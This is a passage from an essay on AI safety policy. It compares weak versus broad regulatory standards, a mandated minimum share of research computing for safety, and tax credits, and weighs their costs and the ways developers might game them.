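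The effect of a standard also depends on which companies have to meet it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general-purpose developer and the specialists who adapt its technology. Weak rules for the specialists alone can reduce safety, while suitable standards for both commit them to an outcome that is safer and performs better than having no rules. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds no such backfiring and attributes the difference to how it treats costs, competition and bargaining. Because the two models disagree, a government would be wise to regulate the general-purpose developer as well as the specialists.

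### A minimum safety share

A law could instead require every developer to spend a fixed share of its research computing on safety. This would cost taxpayers almost nothing, and no developer could gain an advantage by neglecting the work. The requirement would also make capability research more expensive. If the share were one fifth, a developer would need one chip for safety for every four it used for capability research, which would add 25 percent to the cost of those four. Gan's model of the race leaves out this effect because it assumes that computing taken from customers costs developers nothing, so it may exaggerate how much they would speed up.

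Proposals vary widely on how much of AI research spending should go to safety. Gan cites a call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A one-third share would add 50 percent to the cost of capability research. Anthropic used about 6 percent of its research computing for safety in one week of 2026.

The main weakness of a minimum share is that it gives developers no reason to care what they get for the money. A developer that doesn't want to do safety research can fill its quota with repetitive tests, or with capability work labeled as safety research. Outsiders can often tell whether chips are training a model or serving customers, but they can't easily tell safety research from capability research. With a tax credit, the developer still pays three quarters of the cost, so it has some reason to choose useful projects.

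The law could combine the two by requiring a modest share of safety research from every developer and paying the credit only on research above that share, so the government would not pay for required work. Developers would still be free to speed up, as they are under the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies promised safety controls and audits but accepted no limit on pace. In Gan's model, one developer slowing down alone achieves only about 27 percent of what the same limit achieves when it binds all three.
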